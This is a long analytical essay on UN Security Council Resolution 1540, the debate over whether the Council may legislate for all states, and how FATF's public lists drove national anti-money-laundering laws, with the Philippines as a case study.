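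The sponsors kept the whole text under Chapter VII and gave spoken assurances instead. Britain's representative told the meeting that the draft did not authorise enforcement against anyone and that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision". The American representative said much the same. These statements carry some legal weight because the International Court of Justice considers the discussions leading to a resolution when it interprets one, but a sentence in the resolution would have carried more.

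Malaysia had asked the Council not to rush, but the vote came six days later. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) concluded in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal paper for the London institute Chatham House, that the debate had led to very few amendments and that the real negotiations had taken place in private. The sponsors did remove the phrase "illicit acquisition", which implied that some acquisition of these weapons might be lawful, and moved the protection for existing treaties from near the end of the text to paragraph 5.

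Pakistan voted in favour, making the vote unanimous. *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published by Pakistan's UN mission, gives Akram's explanation that the sponsors had revised the draft three times and met the country's major concerns. The final text met few of them. Pakistan probably cared more about the American representative's assurance in the debate that the resolution would set a standard for the future "rather than judging past actions". Khan had confessed less than three months earlier, so Pakistan's government must have welcomed that assurance.

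### What states must do

The first three paragraphs of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) contain its binding duties. Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them.

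Paragraph 3 is the most demanding. Every state must have "appropriate effective" measures to:

- account for weapons and related materials, and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police its borders against trafficking and brokering;
- control exports, transit and re-export, including the financing and transport of such trade, with penalties for violations.

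These controls apply to government laboratories as well as private firms, so the resolution goes well beyond its stated concern with private actors. It does not define "appropriate" or "effective". Ahlström concluded that each state would essentially decide what they meant, and that lawmakers would get little help from the negotiating history because the Council had not published it.

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. An ordinary company that ships a chemical weapons ingredient without the necessary licence therefore counts, whatever its motive. Khan is a less clear case. Ahlström treats his network as an obvious example, but Datan doubts it because the network was so entangled with the Pakistani state that nobody could say where official authority ended. A government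 that wants to deny responsibility for such a network has reason to keep that boundary unclear.

A footnote to the resolution defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed for these weapons, which excludes trucks and crewed aircraft. It defines related materials as goods and technology "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", or on national control lists, that could help make the weapons or their means of delivery. "Arrangements" means the export-control groups, which the footnote does not name.

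The Australia Group, one of these clubs, lists corrosion-resistant reactor vessels, which can be used to make pesticide or nerve agent. A country outside the group, with no control list of its own, might read the footnote as requiring it to control exports of these vessels. Pakistan rejected that reading in the debate, saying that outsiders did not have to accept lists drawn up by "closed regimes". The committee has never required a particular list, so in practice Pakistan's view has prevailed. The Council came close to incorporating the clubs' lists by reference in 2004, but the reference was too vague to oblige any country to control a specific item.

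Under Article 103 of the Charter, the Council's orders normally override treaty duties. In paragraph 5, however, the Council decided that nobody should interpret the resolution in a way that conflicts with the three weapons treaties or changes the rights and duties of their parties. It also left unchanged the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects under the nuclear treaty, and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects under the chemical one. The resolution still binds states outside the treaties. India, Israel and Pakistan did not have to join the nuclear treaty, but since April 2004 they have had to control nuclear materials and exports.

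### The committee, its experts and the matrix

The 1540 Committee consists of the Council's fifteen members and works by consensus. It began work in June 2004, and its first experts started in February 2005. The Council formalized the group of experts in 2011, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The group should now have nine members. The UN Secretary-General appoints them only after the committee approves them, so any one of the fifteen states can hold up an appointment.

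The experts' main product is the matrix, a table for each UN member. Its rows break the resolution into specific questions, such as whether the country has a licensing authority, a control list, checks on the final user of an export or rules on goods in transit. Separate columns cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If a government reports only a law against chemical weapons, the experts record it in the chemical column and leave the others empty. They rely mostly on the government's own reports and add other official information. The committee then approves and publishes the table.

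Anyone can look up which laws a country has reported under resolution 1540, whereas the equivalent surveys under resolution 1373 are confidential. The matrix also gives governments a fairly concrete list of what to legislate on, which the resolution lacks. But the committee does not find a state in breach because a box is empty.

The Stimson Center found that the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, and may not tell it directly how best to carry out the resolution. They cannot advise a country with a large chemical industry and no nuclear facilities to start with chemicals, because all the duties officially have equal weight. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider a technical reference guide for governments, but the committee never produced one. Committee members have disagreed for years about whether the experts should evaluate states'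 progress or only help those that ask.

States were slow to report. Only 59 had done so by the deadline of 28 October 2004, though Britain had circulated its own report as a model. After two years 129 had reported, while the committee for resolution 1373 had heard from all 191 members in little more than two years. The 1540 Committee wrote to the last eight non-reporting states in June 2024, and its chair met several of them. According to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, an account of an August 2025 Council briefing, the total was still 185 out of 193.

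### Renewals and the review of 2027

The resolution's duties have no end date, but the committee's mandate expires unless the Council renews it. The mandate first ran for two years, and the Council extended it by two years in 2006 (resolution 1673), three in 2008 (resolution 1810) and ten in 2011 (resolution 1977). The Council added two short extensions in 2021 and 2022 because the pandemic had delayed a comprehensive review of how states were carrying out the resolution. Some states had accepted the committee as temporary, but resolution 2663 of 30 November 2022 renewed its mandate until 30 November 2032, 28 years after it was created.

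Several governments kept objecting after the vote. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes a February 2007 Council debate in which Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council acting as a legislator and Cuba criticised the text's "deliberately ambiguous provisions". But every renewal of the committee's mandate has passed. Long mandates also protect the committee from the frequent bargaining that the staff supporting resolution 1373 have faced.

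Recent disputes have been about the committee's ordinary business, including the programme of work it must agree on each year. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a statement to the Council, the UK government welcomed agreement on that year's programme and warned that after recent experience such agreement "cannot be taken for granted". Security Council Report found that in March 2026 only six of the nine experts were in post and the committee was still considering candidates for the other three. The Council had not yet decided who would chair its committees that year, so Britain, as the usual vice-chair, submitted the programme for February 2026 to January 2027.

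The next comprehensive review is due in 2027. Security Council Report noted that the committee adopted a paper in December 2025 on how to conduct it. States that want the experts to assess progress can ask for this during the review, but the committee decides by consensus, so one member could block the request.

### What changed in national law

In April 2006 the committee published its first substantive account of the laws that states had in place. Ahlström reviewed it and found that, of the 129 states that had reported, 80 had some export controls on goods related to these weapons and 69 had penalties for breaking them. Only 36 prohibited private actors from acquiring means of delivery. Just 16 controlled the financing of such exports, and 9 controlled transport services for them.

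Much of what states reported was older than the resolution. Many listed existing export laws, or laws they had passed to carry out the three treaties, and the committee told them that these were not enough. Britain, for example, could cite acts from 1974, 1996 and 2001. Coverage was best for chemical weapons, which Ahlström credits mostly to a separate campaign by the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Comprehensive controls existed mainly in countries that belonged to the export-control clubs. The duties on finance, transport and means of delivery were largely new in 2004, so they are a better test of the resolution's own influence. Most states had done little to meet them after two years.

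States have adopted many more laws since then, but it is hard to say how many they would have adopted anyway. The committee had no baseline count from April 2004, and governments were also under other pressures to act. Pakistan, for example, passed an export control act for nuclear and biological goods in September 2004, five months after the resolution. But it had told the Council in April that it was already improving its controls, and after Khan's confession it would have faced American demands for a new law even without a UN vote.

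Malaysia, where the factory had made Khan's centrifuge parts, took much longer. Its lower house passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, the month of a nuclear security summit in Washington. The resolution had already bound Malaysia for six years, which suggests the legal duty alone was not enough. The duty may still have helped, because officials who wanted the law could present it as an obligation to the United Nations instead of a favour to the Americans.

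Any effect on the weapons themselves is even harder to show. Terrorists have not used a nuclear weapon, but they had not done so before 2004 either. The Islamic State group made and used sulphur mustard, a chemical weapon, in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s. Resolution 1540 bound both countries, but neither could enforce its laws in the territory the group held.

The resolution probably makes the most difference in small countries that have little relevant industry and belong to none of the export-control clubs. In July 2026 Gambia's defence ministry and the UN's disarmament office opened a two-day workshop for officials on carrying out the resolution, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026). The Council had made export control laws compulsory 22 years earlier. If Gambia now passes one, resolution 1540 will deserve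 much of the credit.

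## May the Security Council legislate for all states?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Security Council may make general law for every state. The UN Charter neither expressly grants this power nor rules it out. The Council has made such law anyway, most clearly in resolutions 1373 and 1540. Any small group that wants the Council to make its rules binding on all states would rely on the same disputed power.

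### What counts as Council legislation

Council legislation is a binding Security Council decision that imposes general, open-ended duties on all states and is not tied to a particular conflict or country. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, treats general and abstract duties as its defining feature. A duty is abstract if it applies to everyone who fits a description, now or later, as an ordinary criminal statute does.

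In the 1990s the Council administered territories, drew borders and set up war crimes tribunals. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that these measures all served to restore peace after a conflict in a particular place, and that resolution 1373 was the first not tied to such a conflict.

Sanctions also bind every state, so people easily mistake them for legislation. The difference lies in whom they target and when they end.

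| Type of decision | Example | Whom states must act against | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a country | Resolution 1718 (North Korea) | One named country | When the Council lifts the sanctions |
| Terrorist listings | Resolution 1267 (Taliban, later al-Qaida) | People and groups that a Council committee names | When the committee removes the name |
| Council legislation | Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | Anyone who fits a general description | No end point |

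Listings are the closest to legislation. Resolution 1390 of January 2002, which Stromseth's *The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Role* examined alongside resolution 1373, applied to al-Qaida's members wherever they were. But a state only has to freeze the assets of the people listed, and it has no say in who is listed. *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (Alvarez, 2003) cited a report that the United States had proposed the vast majority of the roughly 200 people listed by August 2002. Resolution 1373 lets each government choose the names, but it requires governments to rewrite their criminal law.

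Writers disagree about which resolutions count as legislation. Ezra complains that many argue about "global legislation" without defining it. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, adds resolution 1422 of 2002, which asked the International Criminal Court to hold off for a year on cases against peacekeepers from states that had not joined it. Hou (2023) adds measures against migrant smuggling. The best known of these, resolution 2240 of 2015, allowed states to inspect and seize smugglers' boats off Libya, also for a year. Neither resolution created open-ended duties, so neither is Council legislation in the strict sense.

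### The argument from the Charter

The case for the power has five premises:

1. The Council may decide what is a threat to the peace.
2. A threat can be general, with no particular country or crisis behind it.
3. Article 41 does not list every measure the Council may take.
4. UN members agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions.
5. No state voted against resolution 1373 or resolution 1540.

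Article 39 lets the Council determine the existence of "any threat to the peace" but doesn't define the term. In the April 2004 debate on resolution 1540, Pakistan objected that the danger of private groups spreading weapons of mass destruction might be real but was not imminent, and so was not a threat under Article 39. This objection is weak, because the article doesn't mention imminence. The category's lack of a clear limit is more worrying. *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (Szasz, 2002) cites a Council summit statement of January 1992 that instability in the "economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become a threat to peace. Read literally, that would let the Council's fifteen members legislate on debt or carbon emissions. *Legislator of Last Resort* (Opinio Juris, 2007) partly answers this concern by arguing that the spread of weapons is a carefully limited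 subject close to the Council's main job. That argument is harder to make for terrorism, which the Council has never defined.

The main objection to the Council acting against general threats is that the Charter gave it policing powers rather than legislative ones. In 2003 the lawyer Matthew Happold argued in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* that the Council may use its Chapter VII powers only in response to a specific situation. The Council's earlier practice mostly fits his view. For example, when it called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace in 1998, it was responding to nuclear tests by India and Pakistan.

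Ahlström replied that this limit comes from the Council's habits and not from the wording of Article 39. That seems right as a reading of the text. There is also a practical objection to the limit, since a smuggling network or terrorist group may operate in a dozen countries and the Council can't deal with it by naming one of them. But Happold also worried about how the Charter divides power, which the wording of one article doesn't settle.

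Under Article 41, the Council's measures "may include" those listed. In *Tadić* (1995), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the Council had been entitled to create it, and held that the list only gives examples. Ahlström relied on this ruling to defend resolution 1540. The ruling shows that the list is open, but it is weaker support for permanent duties on all states, because the tribunal dealt with crimes in one region's wars.

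Ahlström also mentions an objection that applies only to resolution 1540. Articles 11 and 26 of the Charter give the United Nations only an advisory role in the general regulation of armaments. The best reply is that the resolution doesn't limit any government's arsenal, although it does set rules for how governments guard what they have.

### Consent and the courts

States normally take on new duties by signing and ratifying treaties. Indonesia told the Council in 2004 that legal obligations "can only be created and assumed on a voluntary basis", and Cuba said much the same. Defenders of the Council's power to legislate answer that states consented when they joined the United Nations. Under Article 24 of the Charter, they gave the Council primary responsibility for peace and security so that it could act promptly on their behalf.

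Lawyers disagree about what UN members agreed to in Article 25, which refers to carrying out decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Ahlström explains that this phrase can mean that only decisions within the Council's powers are binding. Some lawyers reject that reading because each government could then judge for itself whether to obey. India came close to claiming that right in the debate, when it refused in advance to accept "externally prescribed norms or standards, whatever their source" on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction.

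Alvarez objected that the Council was bypassing the multilateral treaty, the usual way for states to pursue a common interest. He found no other international body that can make law for the whole world, override existing treaties and back its rules with sanctions or force. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for instance, adopts standards by majority, but only for aviation, and governments can opt out.

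No court can annul a Council resolution, whereas a national parliament with such powers would usually face a constitutional court. In 2004 India asked the Council, "who will monitor the monitors?" The International Court of Justice said in a 1962 opinion on UN expenses that it would presume that UN action serving one of the organisation's purposes is within the UN's powers. In 1992 it refused to shield Libya from the Council's demands over the Lockerbie bombing, because duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties.

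Courts can still review what governments do to carry out a resolution. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's list, because the EU had given him no chance to answer the evidence against him. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down a British order that implemented resolution 1373, because ministers had gone further than the resolution required, freezing the assets of people they only suspected of involvement in terrorism, without asking Parliament. Parliament restored the power about two weeks later.

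This kind of review protects individuals only where courts are independent. To close this gap, Sweden asked the Council in 2004 to guarantee access to national courts for anyone who claimed that implementing resolution 1540 had violated their rights. The final text contains no such guarantee.

### Whether silence means acceptance

The open debate of April 2004 is better evidence of what governments thought than the unanimous votes on the two resolutions, because only fifteen states voted on each. Almost all governments wanted to keep these weapons from terrorists, but they disagreed about the Council's role.

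Russia argued most strongly in favour, saying the Council was "not only entitled but also obligated" to adopt binding measures on international security. It cited resolution 984 of 1995, a poor precedent because it mostly took note of promises by the nuclear powers. Spain said openly that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and was competent to do so. Britain avoided the word "legislating" and argued that only the Council could act with enough speed and authority.

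A middle group accepted legislation as an exception. Switzerland would allow it "only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need". Algeria thought the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but supported action because no binding standards existed. Singapore preferred a treaty but thought there was no time for one. New Zealand called the draft "a critical stopgap measure rather than an optimal solution". The Philippines said the draft departed from time-tested ways of creating obligations, but was one of the resolution's seven sponsors six days later.

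A state could vote for resolution 1540 without accepting that the Security Council may legislate for all states. Pakistan voted for it but said at the same meeting that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" (UN Security Council, 2004).

Ahlström suggested instead judging a resolution that may exceed the Council's powers by whether states carry it out. Both resolutions do well by that test, since nearly every state has reported to both committees and no government has openly refused to comply. Yet governments also report because they want aid or fear trouble with the United States. States seem to have accepted these two resolutions as binding, but that does not mean they have agreed that the Council may legislate whenever it likes.

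Wang reaches a similar conclusion by a stranger argument. Wang describes the resolutions as *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for something other than its proper purpose, but still considers them binding and within the Council's powers.

### Legal but not necessarily legitimate

Ezra separates arguments about whether the Council has the authority to legislate from arguments about whether legislating is appropriate. The first question is legal and depends on the Charter. The second is about legitimacy, meaning whether the states bound by a rule have good reason to accept it as fairly made. The Council could act legally but without legitimacy, as a parliament might if it rushed a bill through overnight.

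Some critics object to what they call a deliberative deficit. The Council settles its texts in private, and members need not give reasons that would persuade governments outside the Council. When it adopted resolution 1373, nobody spoke. This objection is stronger than the lack of a vote for every state, which the Council can't remedy, because the Council could easily give every state a hearing. New Zealand warned in 2004 that outsiders would not accept the new resolution if they thought a small group was drafting laws for them in private.

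The treaty process is not always fairer, though, because a state can stay outside a treaty and leave its neighbours exposed to the danger. New Zealand supported the draft partly because it would restrain states that had deliberately stayed out of the weapons treaties. Opinio Juris also argues that uniform duties treat states as formal equals, although it considers the Council more legitimate as an enforcer than as a legislator.

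Legitimacy also matters in practice, because the Council needs national officials to carry out its laws. India linked the limited implementation of resolution 1373 to the Council's habit of bypassing international consensus. It offered no proof, and a lack of money and staff also explains much of the shortfall.

### Four proposed limits

States and lawyers who accept that the Security Council may legislate for all states have suggested conditions for doing so. The main ones are that the need is urgent, the duties are proportionate to the threat, the Council consults widely, and the rules are temporary.

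Resolution 1373 was clearly urgent. The case for urgency was weaker for resolution 1540, since its sponsors had seven months to prepare it, although a treaty would probably have taken years. Pakistan pointed out that states had already spent eight years negotiating checks for the biological weapons treaty, and that the result was then rejected. The United States had led that rejection in 2001, so it was poorly placed to cite the slowness of treaties as a reason to go to the Council.

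Proportionality is a problem for resolution 1373, because its duties cover whatever a government chooses to call terrorism. Resolution 1540 does somewhat better, because it deals with three kinds of weapons and, as France stressed in the debate, lets each state choose its own penalties and practical measures. But a country with no relevant industry has the same duties as one with a large industry. South Africa also warned that controls on materials with peaceful uses could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

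The two resolutions differ most in how much consultation preceded them. The Council adopted resolution 1373 without any organised consultation outside its membership. It held an open debate on resolution 1540, and the sponsors briefed regional groups, though the debate changed little in the text.

Neither resolution has a time limit. Switzerland wanted the Council to treat resolution 1540 as provisional and review it in light of experience, and several states expected a treaty to replace it. The General Assembly adopted a convention against nuclear terrorism in 2005, but it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons and did not replace the resolution. The Council later scheduled reviews of how states were implementing resolution 1540, not of whether its duties should continue.

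A time limit is probably the most important condition. It would have made the argument from urgency much easier to accept, because an emergency can justify skipping the treaty process for a few years but not permanently. It would also have reversed the effect of the veto. Any permanent member can now stop the Council from ending the rules, but with a time limit the sponsors would have needed fresh agreement to keep them.

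### Foreign fighters and passenger data

By 2014 thousands of people had travelled to Syria and Iraq to join the Islamic State and similar groups. On 24 September that year the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2178, with the US president, Barack Obama, in the chair and more than a hundred states as co-sponsors. The resolution required all states to make it a serious crime to travel abroad, or try to, for terrorism or terrorist training. States also had to criminalise funding or organising such travel.

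Resolution 2178 is Council legislation by the strict definition. It names the Islamic State, but its main duties cover travel to any country to join any terrorist group, and they have no end date. It requires states to respect human rights and refugee law as they suppress recruitment and travel, whereas resolution 1373 mentions human rights only in its non-binding clause on asylum seekers. Like resolution 1373, it does not define terrorism, so its safeguards depend on governments that may define the crime very broadly.

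The Global Counterterrorism Forum, a club of about thirty members, had already drawn up a set of good practices on foreign fighters, the Hague–Marrakech Memorandum. The Council praised this work in the preamble to resolution 2178 but did not make the memorandum binding.

Resolution 2396 of December 2017 dealt with fighters who were returning home or moving on. It ordered states to obtain passenger details from airlines before arrival, build systems for analysing booking records, develop watch lists, and collect biometric data such as fingerprints. In 2014 the Council had only "called upon" states to require the advance passenger details. The International Civil Aviation Organization had already made advance passenger information one of its standards, but a government can opt out of a standard by notifying the organisation, whereas it cannot opt out of the Council's decision.

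Wang's conclusion that the Council has largely refrained from legislating in the past decade understates what it did. Wang cites earlier resolutions, the General Assembly's 2006 counter-terrorism strategy and aviation guidelines as precedents for much of this content, but the same rule has a different legal effect once every state must follow it, and the duty to punish travel was mostly new. Resolution 2462 of 2019 also required states to criminalise the funding of terrorists even where nobody can link the money to a particular attack. Resolutions 2178 and 2396 extend the practice of legislating within counter-terrorism, but not to new subjects.

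### Why the Council rarely legislates

Talmon predicted at the start of his article that the Council would have to legislate more and more. Szasz also thought this new tool could benefit the world if the Council used it prudently, and he had proposed a new approach to a ban on nuclear tests as early as 1992. The 1996 test-ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and a Council decision would have been an obvious way to avoid that requirement. But in resolution 2310 of September 2016, the Council only urged states to ratify the treaty.

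Wang attributes the restraint to growing divisions among the permanent members and to the Council having learned from the objections to resolution 1540. The first reason is probably more important, since similar objections did not prevent resolution 2178. The choice of subjects also matters, because the Council's general laws all target private people whom the five permanent members regard as enemies. These laws require some administrative work from the five governments but barely limit their freedom of action, whereas a ban on nuclear tests would restrict the governments themselves.

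A shared danger may not lead the Council to legislate if its permanent members disagree about who is to blame. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to support the UN Secretary-General's call for a ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over the World Health Organization. It did not try to set general duties on disease control.

The Council also failed to agree on weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The next month the Council voted on a broader Russian draft against all weapons in space, which received seven votes in favour and seven against. Both drafts relied mainly on requests and would have created far fewer binding duties than resolution 1373.

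## How the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations became global law

More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and nearly all have rewritten parts of their banking and criminal law to meet them. The Security Council has never ordered states to follow the recommendations, and FATF has no power to do so. FATF brought about these changes mostly by publishing lists of countries that fell short. Banks check customers in listed countries more closely, or governments fear that they will, so the governments change their laws to get off the list.

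### From drug money to terrorist financing

The United States made money laundering a crime in 1986. The political scientist Julia Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that American officials soon saw that a national law would not stop launderers and would put American banks at a disadvantage. They took the matter to the G7, whose leaders set up FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. The G7 countries and the European Commission brought in eight other countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland were well known for bank secrecy, which made their membership important despite their small size.

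The new body finished its forty recommendations the following spring. They asked governments to punish the laundering of drug money, and to make banks identify their customers and keep records for at least five years. Governments could either require banks to report suspicious transactions or merely permit them to. The 1996 revision called for mandatory reporting and extended the rules beyond drug money. In 2003 FATF added lawyers, accountants, estate agents and casinos to the businesses that must check their customers.

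Terrorist financing differs from money laundering in that the money may be legal, and the financier hides its destination rather than its origin. Morse noted that the 11 September attacks cost between $300,000 and $500,000, and that most of the money for the hijackers moved through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged as suspicious. Zagaris (2004), in *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism*, describes how governments then combined their rules on laundering and terrorist financing.

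FATF met in Washington at the end of October 2001 and issued eight special recommendations on terrorist financing. The first was that states ratify the 1999 UN convention and carry out resolution 1373. Others covered freezing terrorists' assets, regulating informal money transfers, attaching the sender's name to wire transfers and reviewing the laws on charities. FATF added a ninth, on people who carry cash across borders, in October 2004. In 2012 it merged all its recommendations into a single set of forty and added measures against financing weapons of mass destruction.

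### A club of 40 in a network of 200

FATF has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Indonesia joined most recently, in 2023. Almost every large economy belongs, although Russia's membership is suspended. The permanent secretariat in Paris is small. Zerden (2022) counted 65 people there in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book on FATF.

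Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group or MONEYVAL in Europe. The whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026). A country that joins a regional body promises to meet FATF's standards and to let experts from other countries review its laws and practice. The regional bodies can send delegates to FATF's meetings and comment on drafts, but FATF's own members set the standards by consensus. Morse called this "a very unequal system" and said that early coercion had helped to create it.

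Through the network, nearly every government formally committed to FATF's rules without the United Nations. But many did little to follow them, so FATF still needed a way to make them act.

### How a public list changes national law

FATF publishes its lists three times a year, in February, June and October. A country with enough failing ratings in its review goes to a special group, which normally gives it about a year to improve. If the country does not improve enough in that time, FATF negotiates an action plan with its government and puts it on the grey list. The black list is for countries that FATF considers the most dangerous or uncooperative.

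| List | Countries after the October 2026 meeting | What FATF asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial dealings with the country |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Make banks apply stricter checks |
| Grey list | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Vietnam and others | Take the listing into account when judging risk |

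National authorities and banks add most of the pressure on grey-listed countries. FATF itself doesn't ask banks to apply stricter checks to every customer from those countries. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury told American banks to consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies. EU law does require extra checks on business with countries on the European Commission's own high-risk list, which usually follows FATF's.

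Banks have good reason to be careful. Regulators expect them to look harder at riskier customers but don't say exactly who these are, and they fine banks heavily for mistakes. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money-laundering and sanctions failures. A list from an expert body is easy to enter into a risk model and to defend to a regulator. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, says that many banks rely on automated systems and update a country's risk rating only when FATF publishes its statement.

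Suppose a German customer owes money to a furniture maker in a newly listed country. The customer's bank asks for more documents, and the payment arrives two weeks late. The furniture maker's own bank pays more for its accounts with foreign banks, or loses some of them, and passes the cost on. Local bankers then ask the finance minister for the laws FATF wants. Banks rarely lobby for stricter regulation of themselves, but here it costs them less than staying on the list.

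Morse calls this process unofficial market enforcement. Zerden explains that it leaves a listed government with nobody to bargain with over the damage. FATF can truthfully say it never told banks to hold back, and each bank can say it is only managing its own risk. The arrangement also spares powerful members the diplomatic trouble of imposing sanctions themselves.

### The Philippines on and off the lists

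The Philippines belongs to the Asia/Pacific Group but not to FATF, which has listed it three times. The first listing came in June 2000, when the country had strict bank secrecy and no law against money laundering. A year later FATF threatened countermeasures unless the government passed significant legislation by 30 September 2001. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo signed the country's first anti-laundering act on 29 September.

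FATF thought the act was too weak, partly because banks had to report only very large transactions. It threatened countermeasures again, and in March 2003 the Philippine Congress lowered the reporting threshold from 4 million pesos to 500,000. FATF removed the country from the list in February 2005.

In October 2010 FATF put the Philippines on the new grey list. One of the main gaps was that the country had still not made financing terrorism a separate crime, nine years after resolution 1373 ordered every state to do so. In Morse's figures, foreign banks' lending to the Philippines changed little at first, then fell steeply as the listing continued and FATF threatened to move the country to a harsher category. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos working abroad, whose remittances are a large part of the economy. The remittance industry became an important supporter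 of reform.

In June 2012, President Benigno Aquino of the Philippines signed two laws on the same day. One made terrorist financing a crime in its own right, and the other made it easier for investigators to examine suspicious bank accounts. A third law, in February 2013, extended the country's money-laundering rules to more crimes and more kinds of business. FATF took the Philippines off the list in June 2013.

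The 2013 law left out casinos. In February 2016 thieves stole $81 million from an account of Bangladesh's central bank and moved most of it through a bank branch in Manila to casinos. Congress brought casinos under the law in 2017. FATF put the Philippines back on the grey list in June 2021, with an action plan that included closer control of casino tours for wealthy gamblers. It took the country off the list in February 2025.

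Philippine legislators acted close to FATF's deadlines and gave it roughly what it was checking for. That timing is hard to explain without the lists. But a country can satisfy FATF and still have a serious gap, as the Bangladesh theft showed.

### How strong is the evidence?

FATF examined 47 jurisdictions for its first blacklist, and in 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 of them as "non-cooperative countries and territories". These included Russia, Israel and Indonesia, which all later joined FATF. It called for countermeasures against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 from the list, generally after their governments passed new laws.

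The listed governments changed their laws, but it is less clear whether the first list did much economic harm. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Robert Kudrle, who followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found little systematic effect on their share of global finance.

Morse's own research is mainly about the lists that FATF has published since 2010. She compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law against terrorist financing. In 2009 about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed already had such a law, while none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. She estimated that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law, and found that those most dependent on cross-border banking acted fastest.

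The figure of eight calls for some care, for two reasons. FATF lists the countries with the weakest laws, which have the most to change. It also requires a country to improve its law before leaving the list, and its ratings help decide which laws count as strong. Still, the reversal is very large, and the same pattern appears in the Philippines.

Julia C. Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) discusses the few listed states that did not change their laws. From February 2016, FATF's harshest public statement covered only Iran and North Korea. Sanctions had already cut both off from most international banking, so they had much less to lose from a listing than the Philippines did.

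The effect of listing on financial flows is more disputed. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that international banks had moved resources away from listed states. Using quarterly data for 2010 to 2015, she estimated that listing cut cross-border bank lending by about 14%.

Case Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned that result. In later work, they pointed out that missing economic data had reduced Morse's main sample from 47 countries to 10. When they reran the test with all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF never listed, the fall in lending shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no general loss of foreign direct investment, portfolio investment or World Bank aid.

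On one view, banks pay less attention to FATF than governments imagine. A large bank may have to consult dozens of official lists, some of which conflict, and it can buy detailed information on individual customers from specialist firms, so a label for a whole country adds little. FATF's lists work, on this view, because officials believe that being listed does damage, and hardly anyone checks whether it does.

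Other research has found losses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would be a severe shock for most countries. The estimate is based on 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Listed countries usually have other problems that also put investors off, such as corruption or a weak economy, so the paper used a machine-learning method to choose which of many such factors to adjust for, instead of picking them by hand.

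Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is much lower. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. To separate the effect of the listing from what banks already knew, they also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade. Some of the money may have moved to cash, cryptocurrency or informal transfers, which their data do not cover.

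The effect may also have changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, found that listing was associated with worse economic and financial results mainly between 2008 and 2015. In later years, it was associated with improvements in some indicators, such as stock market value. From February 2016, FATF listed only countries that had committed to an action plan, so investors may have begun to see a listing as a promise of reform.

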